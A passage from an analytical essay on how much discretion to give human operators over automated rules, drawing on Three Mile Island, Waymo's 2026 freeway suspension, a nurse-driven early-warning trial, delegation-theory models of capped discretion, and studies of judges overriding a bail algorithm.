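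It is less clear whether the designers could have foreseen the fault. Airbus's safety assessment had identified the danger that false data might cause a dive, but not the pattern of spikes that could produce one. The maker of the data unit had not identified repeated spikes as a way the unit could fail. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the flaw entered the software when Airbus redesigned it in the early 1990s to fix a different problem. The Bureau said engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input, especially when the software switched from one mode to another. This would be an enormous task for a whole flight control system, but it might be feasible for one small change.

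The flaw caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus then rewrote the software. A supporter of preset rules could reasonably call that a good record. The number of real stalls the same protection had prevented would be more informative.

### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators reversed the automatic system's correct response. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

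Two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, falling pressure automatically started the emergency cooling pumps, which began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The reactor was losing water, but the operators thought the system had too much because the level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Steam forming inside the reactor soon pushed more of the remaining water into the tank. The operators shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core was later uncovered for long periods and was badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the pumps running.

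The automatic rule added water when pressure fell, which was the right response to a leak even if nobody knew where the leak was. The operators did not notice that the valve was open. A light on the panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. There were other signs, including high temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve, but more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. One operator, Craig Faust, later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." After more than two hours, somebody who had just come on shift worked out the problem from the temperatures shown in the control room and had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak.

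However, the operators were applying their training, not simply trusting their own judgement over a rule. They had been taught never to let the pressuriser fill up, because that would make the pressure hard to control. In effect, they had two conflicting rules and chose the wrong one. The Commission also found the written procedures so confusing that they could be read as supporting what the operators did.

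The designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which would require a response too fast for people. Small leaks had been studied far less, though they were more likely and developed more slowly, so controlling them could depend on the operators. Roger Mattson, who directed systems safety at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said the prevailing belief was that "the operator was a force for good". Regulators had assumed that people would improve on the automatic response, which is what anyone arguing for discretion has to show.

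The accident had also been foreseen. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps after seeing the water level rise. That reactor was running at only 9% power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, and asked for clear instructions to operators. More than a year later, according to the Commission's findings, no such instructions had reached the plants, so the rule did not reflect the warning and the operators did not know about it.

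### Losing practice

The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, but their training had prepared them much better for normal operation than for a confusing emergency. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation tends to produce this problem. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not automate, including the rare and difficult cases, and no longer do the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

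Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and then overcorrect. A skilled operator who has spent years watching a machine do the job may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge mentions that people who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no time to do so. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling after about five minutes, and the Qantas crew had two minutes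 between the first fault and the first dive.

An automatic system can also hide the information that operators are supposed to notice. If a pipe is slowly becoming blocked, a controller may keep opening a valve to compensate, so the flow looks normal until the valve is fully open. By then the operator must handle a serious fault without having seen it develop.

Bainbridge's argument raises problems for both sides. It supports the claim that rules are incomplete, because written procedures cannot cover every case and operators have to fill the gaps. But it also gives reasons to doubt that operators in a highly automated plant will notice what is missing or respond well. Sleep loss adds to these doubts at night, because it makes people slower to adapt to new conditions. Designers who want to rely on operators' judgement in rare emergencies therefore have to maintain it. Bainbridge suggests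 letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or training them in simulators. The plants that run best may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies for diagnosis.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical article that does not measure how much skill operators lose, but its main claims have lasted well. In *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023), two human factors specialists say that the same problems persist 40 years later. They recommend keeping people in active control of a task until a machine can reliably take over all of it, and using the technology in the meantime to give them better information. They acknowledge that waiting has a drawback, because an imperfect machine may already be safer than the people it would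 replace. They cite estimates that automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so nobody on board is responsible for noticing what the software misses. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that another had tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. The department called the repeated entries an imminent hazard to public safety, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides across the country.

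Designers can foresee roadworks. The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken corrective steps. It had also issued a recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The designers knew that closures mattered, but their software did not always recognise one or respond correctly. Most human drivers would presumably have noticed the cones and workers and stayed out, but some do enter closed lanes, so we cannot tell from these incidents how much better a person would have done.

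*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a related recall of cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Traffic law has long let an officer on the spot overrule a green light, because a fixed signal can be wrong for the situation. This works only if the driver, human or automated, can understand the officer.

Waymo will continue freeway tests with trained specialists during the suspension, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). If the specialists ride in the cars, they can notice a closure and take over, but they will also have to watch a system that nearly always works, a job Bainbridge thought people do badly.

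### Why memorable cases mislead

These cases don't show how often operators improve on a rule. People remember the dramatic successes, such as Kranz's decision to go ahead on stale data during Apollo 11, or the Lion Air crew who stopped MCAS. Accident investigators mostly see cases where departing from a rule ended badly. Hardly anybody records the times when an operator overrode a rule and it made no difference, or obeyed one and avoided an accident without anyone knowing.

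Suppose operators depart from a rule 1,000 times. They prevent an accident 20 times, cause one 30 times and make no difference the other 950 times. If colleagues retell all 20 successes but trace only five of the accidents to the override, four out of five stories they hear will be about success. An investigator who studies only the 30 accidents will see no successes. The overrides caused more accidents than they prevented, but neither the colleagues nor the investigator could establish that from the cases they know about.

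Waymo's closures raise the same problem for automatic systems. The company's own published analyses report that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A system can make an obvious mistake that almost any person would avoid and still be safer on average than human drivers.

Knowing the outcome also makes the right choice seem more obvious. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told an ending thought it had been more predictable than people who were not told, even when that ending was false. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wrote that falling pressure and a constant temperature "should have clearly alerted" the operators to a leak. The commission may be right, but its members already knew about the leak and did not have to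 interpret those readings while 100 alarms were sounding.

### Measuring what nurses notice

A controlled trial can avoid many of these problems because researchers count every patient, not only the memorable ones. One such trial tested whether hospital staff notice things that the usual measurements miss. Nurses who are worried about a patient often check more frequently, take readings outside the normal schedule and write more comments, even if the pulse and blood pressure still look acceptable. The CONCERN early-warning system uses these patterns in nurses' records to estimate the risk that a patient is getting worse, and shows the result to the whole care team.

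Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) tested it for one year in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems, 37 to use the system and 37 to continue with usual care, and followed 60,893 hospital stays. At any given point in a stay, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units with the system (95% interval: 22% to 47% lower). Patients there also went home sooner. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which might mean that staff were catching problems earlier, reacting to more false alarms, or both.

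This is much stronger evidence than a handful of stories, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from what the nurses noticed. The trial compared the system with usual care, not with an otherwise identical system that ignored nurses' behaviour, so some of the benefit might come from giving staff any extra warning. The staff also knew whether they had the system, which could have influenced their care in other ways. The 35.6% is a reduction in the rate of death over time in hospital, not in the number of patients who died.

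The result supports the claim that people on duty notice important things that the instruments miss, but it does not show that they should be freer to override rules. Designers turned the nurses' worries into an input to a warning system, and doctors and nurses still decided how to respond. The same approach might work elsewhere, for example by counting how often control-room staff call up a particular gauge. But it depends on leaving staff some freedom in how they watch. If a hospital fixed the time of every check and forbade extra ones, the software would lose much of the pattern it relies on.

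## Calculating how much freedom to leave the operator

Operators add both information and error to a decision, so the value of discretion depends on which is larger. In simple cases a designer can calculate this. Few organisations have all the numbers needed, but the calculations show which numbers matter. They also show that letting operators choose freely below a set limit can do better than either a fixed action or full discretion.

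### Squared loss

Suppose the right speed for an ore mill varies from day to day with the hardness of the ore, which only the operator can judge. Let the loss be the square of the difference between the chosen speed and the right speed, so an error of 2 is four times as bad as an error of 1.

The right speed has an average and a variance σ², which is its average squared distance from that average. A designer who must fix one speed in advance does best to choose the average, and the expected loss is then σ². The operator sees the ore and chooses the right speed plus b + ε. Here b is the operator's bias, a steady difference from what the designer would want, and ε is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of τ². The expected loss is

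E[(b + ε)²] = b² + 2b·E[ε] + E[ε²] = b² + τ²

so discretion is better when b² + τ² is less than σ².

If the right speed has a standard deviation of 10, the fixed speed has a mean squared error of 100. An operator who runs the mill 6 units too fast on average, with random errors of about 5, has a mean squared error of 36 + 25 = 61, so discretion is better. If the random errors grow to 9 by the end of a night shift, the operator's mean squared error rises to 36 + 81 = 117, and the fixed speed is better.

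In this comparison, σ² is only the variation that the rule cannot take into account. Suppose a hardness gauge accounts for three-quarters of the variance. A rule that sets the speed from the gauge then has a loss of 25, compared with 61 for even the rested operator. Better instruments therefore weaken the case for discretion, unless they also make the operator more accurate.

Random error does less harm if operators allow for it, and overconfidence in a poor impression can do more harm than the poor impression itself. Suppose the errors of 9 come from misjudging the ore. An operator who knows this can run the mill closer to its average speed, giving the day's impression a weight of 100/181, or about 55%. The random part of the loss then falls from 81 to about 45, which brings the total loss down to 81, below 100 again. An unbiased operator who made this allowance correctly would always do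 better than the fixed speed, which fits Good's theorem.

Some biases are easy to correct. If the operator runs the mill 6 units too fast out of habit, without knowing it, an engineer can adjust the dial by 6 to compensate. This doesn't work on an operator who wants the extra speed, because that operator will notice the adjustment and add the 6 back. The models below are about this second kind of bias.

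### The plant alarm with a second cue

In the plant-alarm example, the best fixed limit on the gauge gives an expected loss of about 2.16 units per decision. Suppose the operator can also hear the machinery, and the sound alone separates danger from safety with a d′ of 1.5. If the errors in the two cues are independent, the combined d′ is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. The best limit on the combined scale is 1.25 + ln(0.495)/2.5, or about 0.97. This limit gives a 16.6% chance of a false alarm and a 6.3% chance of a miss, so the expected loss falls to 4.95 × 0.166 + 10 × 0.063, or about 1.45.

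An operator who used both cues perfectly would therefore save about a third of the cost. But the operator's criterion may drift upwards. Over 10,000 decisions, 100 of them dangerous, the results are:

| Who decides | Misses | False alarms | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on the gauge | 9 | 2,560 | 2.16 |
| Operator, no drift | 6 | 1,650 | 1.45 |
| Operator, drift of 0.65 | 19 | 520 | 2.15 |
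| Operator, drift of 1 | 30 | 240 | 3.10 |
| Operator, drift of 1.6 | 52 | 50 | 5.25 |

The break-even drift is about 0.65. At that point the operator and the fixed limit do equally well under the designer's weighting of errors, but the operator misses twice as many dangers and raises about a fifth as many false alarms. Anyone who thinks the designer gave misses too little weight would switch to the fixed limit at a drift well below 0.65.

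In the last row, the operator raises about as many alarms as there are dangers, as people keeping watch in experiments tend to do. The second cue is then no help, because relying on the operator costs more than twice as much as relying on the gauge alone.

Drift towards caution is a little less harmful. An operator whose criterion falls by 1 incurs a loss of about 2.59, and the break-even point is a fall of about 0.75. If the criterion is right on average but varies randomly from one decision to the next, the variation cancels the whole gain from the second cue when its standard deviation reaches about 0.73.

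### A cap with freedom below it

Suppose the right speed for the mill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the operator judges the ore perfectly but aims 0.2 too high. If loss is the squared error in speed, the best fixed speed is 0.5, with an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. Full discretion gives an expected loss of 0.2², or 0.040.

A designer can do better by capping the speed at 0.8 and leaving the operator free below that. The cap binds, or holds the operator back, when the right speed is above 0.6. On the other 60% of days, the operator still runs 0.2 too fast, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024. When the cap binds, the right speed is between 0.6 and 1, and 0.8 is the midpoint, so those days contribute 0.4 × 0.4²/12, or about 0.005. The total is about 0.029.

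To find the best cap in general, call the right speed θ, the bias b and the cap c. The operator runs at θ + b when that is below the cap and at c otherwise, so the expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

which equals b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3. Its derivative is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The loss at that cap is b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias | Fixed speed | Full discretion | Best cap | Days free of the cap | Loss with the cap |
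|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.4, full discretion is almost twice as bad as the fixed speed, so a designer who compared only those two would take the choice away from the operator. But a cap at 0.6 does about 10% better than the fixed speed, because the operator can slow down when the ore is very hard. The operator's information doesn't become worthless to the designer until the bias reaches 0.5.

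The cap binds on days when the operator would otherwise run faster. Raising it slightly helps on those days if the right speed is above the cap and does harm if it is below. The two effects balance when the cap equals the average right speed on the days it binds. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives this condition for a much wider class of cases. A minimum speed would not help here, since the operator already runs too fast.

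This is the standard example in the theory of delegation, which the economist Bengt Holmström began in 1977 and developed in *On The Theory of Delegation*. A principal, who has the right to decide, lets a better-informed agent choose from a set of permitted actions. Holmström proved that the best set in this case is an interval, so no list of permitted speeds can do better than the cap.

Squared loss counts running too fast and running too slowly as equally bad, which is rarely true in safety work. If running too fast is four times as bad, the derivative becomes 4b² − (1 − c)², so the best cap is 1 − 2b, or 0.6 for a bias of 0.2. The average loss is then 0.160 with full discretion, 0.148 with the best fixed speed (now 1/3), and 0.096 with the cap. The rule keeps the same form, but the cap is much stricter.

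### A person who does not trust their later self

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) reach a similar result for a single person at two different times. If nothing new could happen between planning and acting, the best remedy for the changing preferences Strotz described would be to remove every later choice. Amador and colleagues ask what to do when the person will also learn something relevant before acting.

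An earlier self decides which choices to leave open. A later self then experiences a shock θ, such as an illness, that makes spending more valuable, and divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving, k. The earlier self wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the values of spending and saving. The later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is at most 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. Both selves agree on how much the shock matters.

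Only the later self can observe the shock, so any permission to spend more after a large shock can also be used after a small one. If an outsider could verify the shock, the earlier self could write a plan that fixed the right spending for each shock, and temptation would do no harm.

For example, suppose the sum is $100, U and W are both logarithms, and the shock is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. If β is 0.8, the later self spends 100θ/(θ + 0.8), while the earlier self would have wanted to spend 100θ/(θ + 1). When the shock is 1, the later self spends $55.60 and the earlier self would have wanted to spend $50.

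A later self with a shock of θ makes the choice that the earlier self would have made for a shock of θ/β. After a shock of 1, the later self spends as if the shock were 1.25, which is possible. After a shock of 1.3, it spends as if the shock were 1.625, which is larger than any shock that can occur. No circumstances could justify that much spending, so the earlier self loses nothing by ruling it out. The same is true for every shock above 1.2, where θ/β passes 1.5, the largest possible shock. Above that point, flexibility and commitment do not conflict, and it is best to make all those later selves choose the same amount, which economists call pooling.

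Amador and colleagues prove that pooling should begin somewhat below the point of obvious excess. Spending just under that point could be right, but only after the very largest shocks, and most people who chose it would be overspending. Pooling should start at the shock θₚ for which θₚ/β equals the average of all shocks above θₚ. In the example, θₚ is 1, because 1/0.8 is 1.25, which is also the average of the shocks from 1 to 1.5. The rule is to save at least $44.40, and it binds half the time. When it binds, the later self spends what the earlier self would have chosen for the average of the shocks that make it bind, which is the same balance as in the mill example.

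The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger, rising to about $48.30 if β is 0.6. If β is 0.5 or below, the best rule fixes saving at $50 and leaves no freedom.

Some pooling at the top is part of the best rule for any distribution of shocks that has an upper bound. But a minimum is the whole of the best rule only if large shocks do not become rare too quickly. Amador and colleagues express this as a limit on the density f of the shocks:

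θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

This condition must hold for shocks up to θₚ. With a β of 0.8 the right-hand side is −6, so the density may fall by up to about 6% for each 1% increase in the shock. Any density that never falls meets the condition, and so do many common ones, especially if temptation is weak. If the condition fails, the earlier self could do better than any simple minimum by also forbidding some choices in the middle of the permitted range.

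The same mathematics applies to two separate people when one has the information and the other disagrees about how to use it. Amador and colleagues apply it to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, where the solution is a spending cap. They also apply it to a child who undervalues school, where the solution is a minimum amount of schooling. An operator who gives too little weight to the plant's future safety is much like the later self, and a minimum safety margin serves the same purpose as the minimum saving.

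### A central bank with private information

Kydland and Prescott's argument for binding a government to stable prices leaves out anything the government might know that the public does not. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, add such private information. They agree that a central bank without any should have no discretion. If the bank has some, the best arrangement under their conditions is usually to set a maximum inflation rate and let the bank choose any rate below it.

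In their main example, unemployment is a natural rate U plus expected inflation minus actual inflation. The loss is half the sum of unemployment squared and the squared difference between inflation and θ, the rate that current conditions justify. Only the bank observes θ. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and U is 0.375. Fixing inflation at zero gives a loss of 0.237, and full discretion gives 0.224. The best cap on inflation is 0.25, which binds half the time. It lowers the loss to 0.188 and average inflation to 0.125, compared with 0.375 under full discretion. As U rises, the bank is more tempted to surprise the public with inflation, so the best cap falls. When U reaches 1, the bank has no discretion left.

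| | Holmström | Amador and colleagues | Athey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An employee or other agent | The later self | The central bank |
| What only they know | The right action | How useful spending is now | The inflation rate that conditions justify |
| Source of bias | A taste for higher actions | Impatience | The temptation to surprise the public |
| Best limit in the simple case | A maximum action | A minimum of saving | A maximum inflation rate |

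Athey and colleagues also show that the best cap does not depend on what the bank did in the past, so it does not tighten after a run of high inflation, even though the bank may have been abusing its freedom. In their model the bank wants what society wants, apart from the temptation to create surprise inflation, so a penalty that makes later policy worse hurts everybody. They add that this can change if the public later receives good evidence of what the bank knew when it acted. Plants and airlines often have such evidence, because they record instrument readings and conversations, so the result may not carry over to them.

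### When a simple cap is not the best rule

Suppose the mill's designer also bans speeds between 0.4 and 0.6, in addition to those above 0.8. An operator who would have chosen a speed in this gap now goes to whichever end is closer. Half of these choices move down and half move up, so the operator still runs 0.2 too fast on average, but the error now varies between 0.1 and 0.3. This raises the average loss on those days from 0.040 to 0.043. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, uses this extra variation to explain why gaps normally hurt.

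A gap can help if it moves many more choices down than up, which requires low right speeds to be much more common than slightly higher ones. For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao's condition for doing without gaps is that the density of right speeds never falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/b, which allows a fall of up to about 63% over a distance of b. This condition is easy to meet when the bias is small. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) finds that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough, and *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) reports that a threshold is best for almost all distributions when the bias is small. The case for a cap therefore doesn't depend on the uniform distribution used in the example.

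The result is less secure when only a few right answers are possible. Suppose the right speed for the mill is always either 0 or 1, and the operator still aims 0.2 too high. If the mill has a switch with only those two settings, the operator will choose 0 when 0 is right, because 0 is closer to 0.2 than 1 is. The operator will also choose 1 when 1 is right, so the loss is zero. A dial would let the operator set the speed 0.2 too high, but the switch's only wrong setting is always further from the speed the operator wants than the right one is.

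*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) works out the general case. The best set of choices usually consists of separate points, and a small increase in bias usually does not shrink the set. Its main illustration is a jury that would rather compromise on a lesser charge than fail to agree. The judge's instructions rule out convicting on that charge unless the evidence supports it.

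Many safety decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to stop a reactor or whether to land an aircraft. For these, the designer can limit the conditions in which the operator may choose the riskier option, but not how much the operator does. The alarm calculation fits such decisions better than the mill example does.

### Applying the models to safety

In the basic models, the designer knows which conditions can arise, knows the size and direction of the operator's bias, and is unbiased. The designer cannot use fines or bonuses, and operators get their information without effort. Any of these assumptions can be false in practice.

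#### Conditions outside the expected range

In the mill example, a cap at 0.8 never takes the operator more than 0.2 from the right speed, so full discretion would not have done better on any day. That holds only because the right speed can never be above 1. Suppose that, in an emergency nobody listed, the right speed is 2. The capped operator is then off by 1.2 and loses 1.44, while an operator with full discretion would lose only 0.04. The cap reduces the loss by about 0.011 on an ordinary day, so full discretion is better if such emergencies happen on more than about one day in 130. If the right speed in an emergency were 5, full discretion would be better if emergencies happened on more than about one day in 1,650.

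A designer cannot estimate how often unforeseen conditions will occur from a list of foreseen ones. The best rule can also be very sensitive to how common extreme conditions are. Amador and colleagues give an example in which shocks follow a Pareto distribution, which has no upper bound. The best rule is either complete freedom or none, depending on how quickly large shocks become rare. With a β of 0.8, the switch comes when about 3% of shocks are more than twice the smallest possible one. Two designers who disagreed slightly about that percentage could reach opposite conclusions, and it would take a long record to show which was right.

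Athey and colleagues set the problem aside by defining discretion as flexibility in ordinary times and remarking that everyone agrees rare, exotic events need opt-out clauses. This leaves out much of the debate over safety thresholds. A cap with an emergency exception would avoid the loss of 1.44, but somebody has to decide whether there is an emergency, and an operator who likes to run fast has a reason to think there is. The models therefore support caps for ordinary variation, but they do not show how easily an operator should be able to break one.

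#### An unknown bias

A moderate error in estimating the operator's bias can cancel the entire benefit of a cap. If the designer expects a bias of 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8, but the true bias is 0.4, the loss is 0.088, slightly worse than with the fixed speed. If the designer instead expects a bias of 0.4 and sets the cap at 0.6, but the true bias is 0.2, the loss is 0.040, the same as with no cap.

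Suppose instead that the designer knows the bias is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal chances. The best single cap is 1 − √0.05, or about 0.78. This is a little stricter than the cap of 0.80 for the average bias, because the loss rises with the square of the bias, which gives the larger bias more weight.

A designer may not even know the direction of the bias, since long spells of work seem to push helpline nurses and people on watch in opposite directions. In the mill example, a simple solution is to permit only speeds between 0.2 and 0.8. An operator who aims 0.2 too high never wants to go below 0.2, so only the upper limit affects their choices. Likewise, only the lower limit affects an operator who aims 0.2 too low, since they never want to go above 0.8. The loss is 0.029 in both cases.

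Tanner asks whether the designer should offer operators a choice of rules and learn their bias from what they pick. Less biased operators would accept a rule that permits more extreme actions but forbids some in the middle, while more biased operators would prefer a moderate range with no gap. This helps only if the designer doesn't mind variation too much. If large errors are disproportionately bad, one cap for everybody is best, whatever the mix of biases. Safety designers are probably usually in that position. However, *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013) finds that a choice of rules can be worthwhile when the designer doesn't know how well the operator can interpret information.

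#### Information that takes effort

Operators often have to look for information, and they have less reason to do so if the rule prevents them from using what they find. Aghion and Tirole describe the general trade-off in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*: giving an agent more authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control.

In the mill example with a bias of 0.2, an operator who has not checked the ore runs at 0.7. With full discretion, checking reduces the loss, measured by the operator's own standards, by 0.083. The reduction is only 0.062 under a cap at 0.8, and zero under a fixed speed. An operator who finds checking tiresome may therefore stop once the designer introduces the cap, and the designer then loses the information that made discretion worthwhile.

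Ball and Gao show that the designer can respond by banning the actions around the one an uninformed operator would choose. If the mill's designer bans speeds between 0.6 and 0.8, an operator who has not checked must choose a speed that is probably wrong, so the gain from checking rises from 0.062 to 0.071. When the bias is small, the best rule always contains such a gap. Under some conditions the designer prefers a slightly biased operator to an unbiased one, because a biased operator's uninformed choice differs from the designer's, so the designer loses less by banning it.

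This is ingenious, but it would be strange in a control room, because an operator who checks carefully and finds that 0.7 is about right would not be allowed to use it. Ball and Gao acknowledge that the best rule can force a decision that both sides would want to change afterwards. Requiring the operator to record a hardness reading before choosing a speed might achieve the same thing more safely, if somebody can verify the reading.

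#### A designer with a bias

The calculations treat the designer's preferences as correct. Athey and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, and Amador and colleagues note that their own results require only that the two sides disagree, for whatever reason. The formulas therefore give the same answer whether the operator or the designer is wrong.

Suppose the operator aims for exactly the right speed, but the designer prefers to run 0.2 slower, perhaps because people would blame the designer for an accident but not for lost output. To the designer, the operator seems to have a bias of 0.2. The cap that best suits the designer is 0.6. Measured against the right speed, that cap produces a loss of 0.021 per decision, while full discretion would produce none.

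The designer can also make the opposite mistake. If the designer and the operator are under the same pressure to produce, and both want to run 0.2 too fast, the designer sees no bias and sets no cap, which results in a loss of 0.040. Something like this happened with the O-ring damage before the Challenger launch. Neither mistake would appear in the designer's figures, because they measure only how far the operator's choices differ from the designer's.

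## What studies find when people override a rule

Researchers can tell whether an override helped only if they know what would have happened under the rule, and they often can't observe that. For example, if an operator shuts a plant down, nobody learns whether it would have exploded, and if a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases have an observed outcome, or "label".

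D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made small loans and wanted to automate its decisions. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could test the software's decision because its records showed whether the borrower repaid. It couldn't do this when the software would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because no loan had been made.

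Court records alone can't show whether a judge was right to detain people an algorithm would have released, because they don't show what those people would have done if free. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants. A judge releases 80 of them, and eight commit an offence or miss court, a rate of 10%. If the judge picked the other 20 more or less at random, about two of them would have misbehaved, so the algorithm's rate would also be about 10% and the judge's overrides would have been worthless. If the judge noticed real signs of danger and ten of the 20 would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate would be 18% and the overrides would have been valuable.

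Differences in values also make it harder to compare judges with algorithms. A judge who is simply stricter than the algorithm will probably see fewer offences, and in a raw comparison this would look like skill.

### Bail decisions in an American city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, published in a journal in 2025) avoids both difficulties. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended, so a good decision is unusually easy to define.

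The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges, and converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. The judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. They also saw a written report with information that the algorithm does not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning from a court officer. They generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

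Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, to remove differences in leniency. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This comparison tests only whether the judge or the algorithm predicts misconduct better, and leaves aside who should weigh the costs.

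Angelova and colleagues estimated the unseen outcomes by using the way the court assigned its judges. Within each shift, cases were assigned almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among people with low scores, a judge who releases 80% sees 12% of those released misbehave, and a judge who releases 90% sees 13%. Extending the line through these points to a judge who releases everybody gives 14%, which estimates how the whole low-scoring group would behave. The researchers did this with all 62 judges and repeated it for a range of cut-offs. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers often didn't have to extend the line far. Without the random assignment, if they had assumed the best or the worst about every detained person, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

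An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of 6 points. At the same release rates, defendants' misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, or about 300 extra offences a year. The result hardly changed when only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent new arrests were counted, so the judges were unlikely to have been simply concentrating on the more serious risks.

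They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but this claim is less certain because its standard error is 14 points. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have misbehaved. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the detained and released groups could have been equally risky.

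The algorithm was fairly easy to beat. If the court had released only the people it recommended releasing, an estimated 13.8% would have misbehaved, barely less than the 14.7% for everybody. Other bail algorithms are also fairly weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six of them. In pairs of one person who went on to misbehave and one who did not, the person who misbehaved had the higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the two groups' scores followed normal curves of equal width, this would be a d′ of about 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 2 for the gauge in the plant example.

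#### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and this was not just luck. After allowing for noise, judges' performance in the first and second halves of the period had a correlation of 0.64. The estimates were too imprecise to identify the best judges individually, so Angelova and colleagues separated those who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher under the judges who were likely to be worse than it would have been under the algorithm, and 1.5 points lower under the rest.

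Judges in the better group did not override the algorithm less often than other judges. Experience, sex, race, politics and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Police work was the only background that did, and judges who had done it were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The two groups of judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm did have. If the judges had followed these predictions mechanically, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. Departing from the predictions improved the better judges' results and worsened the other judges' results.

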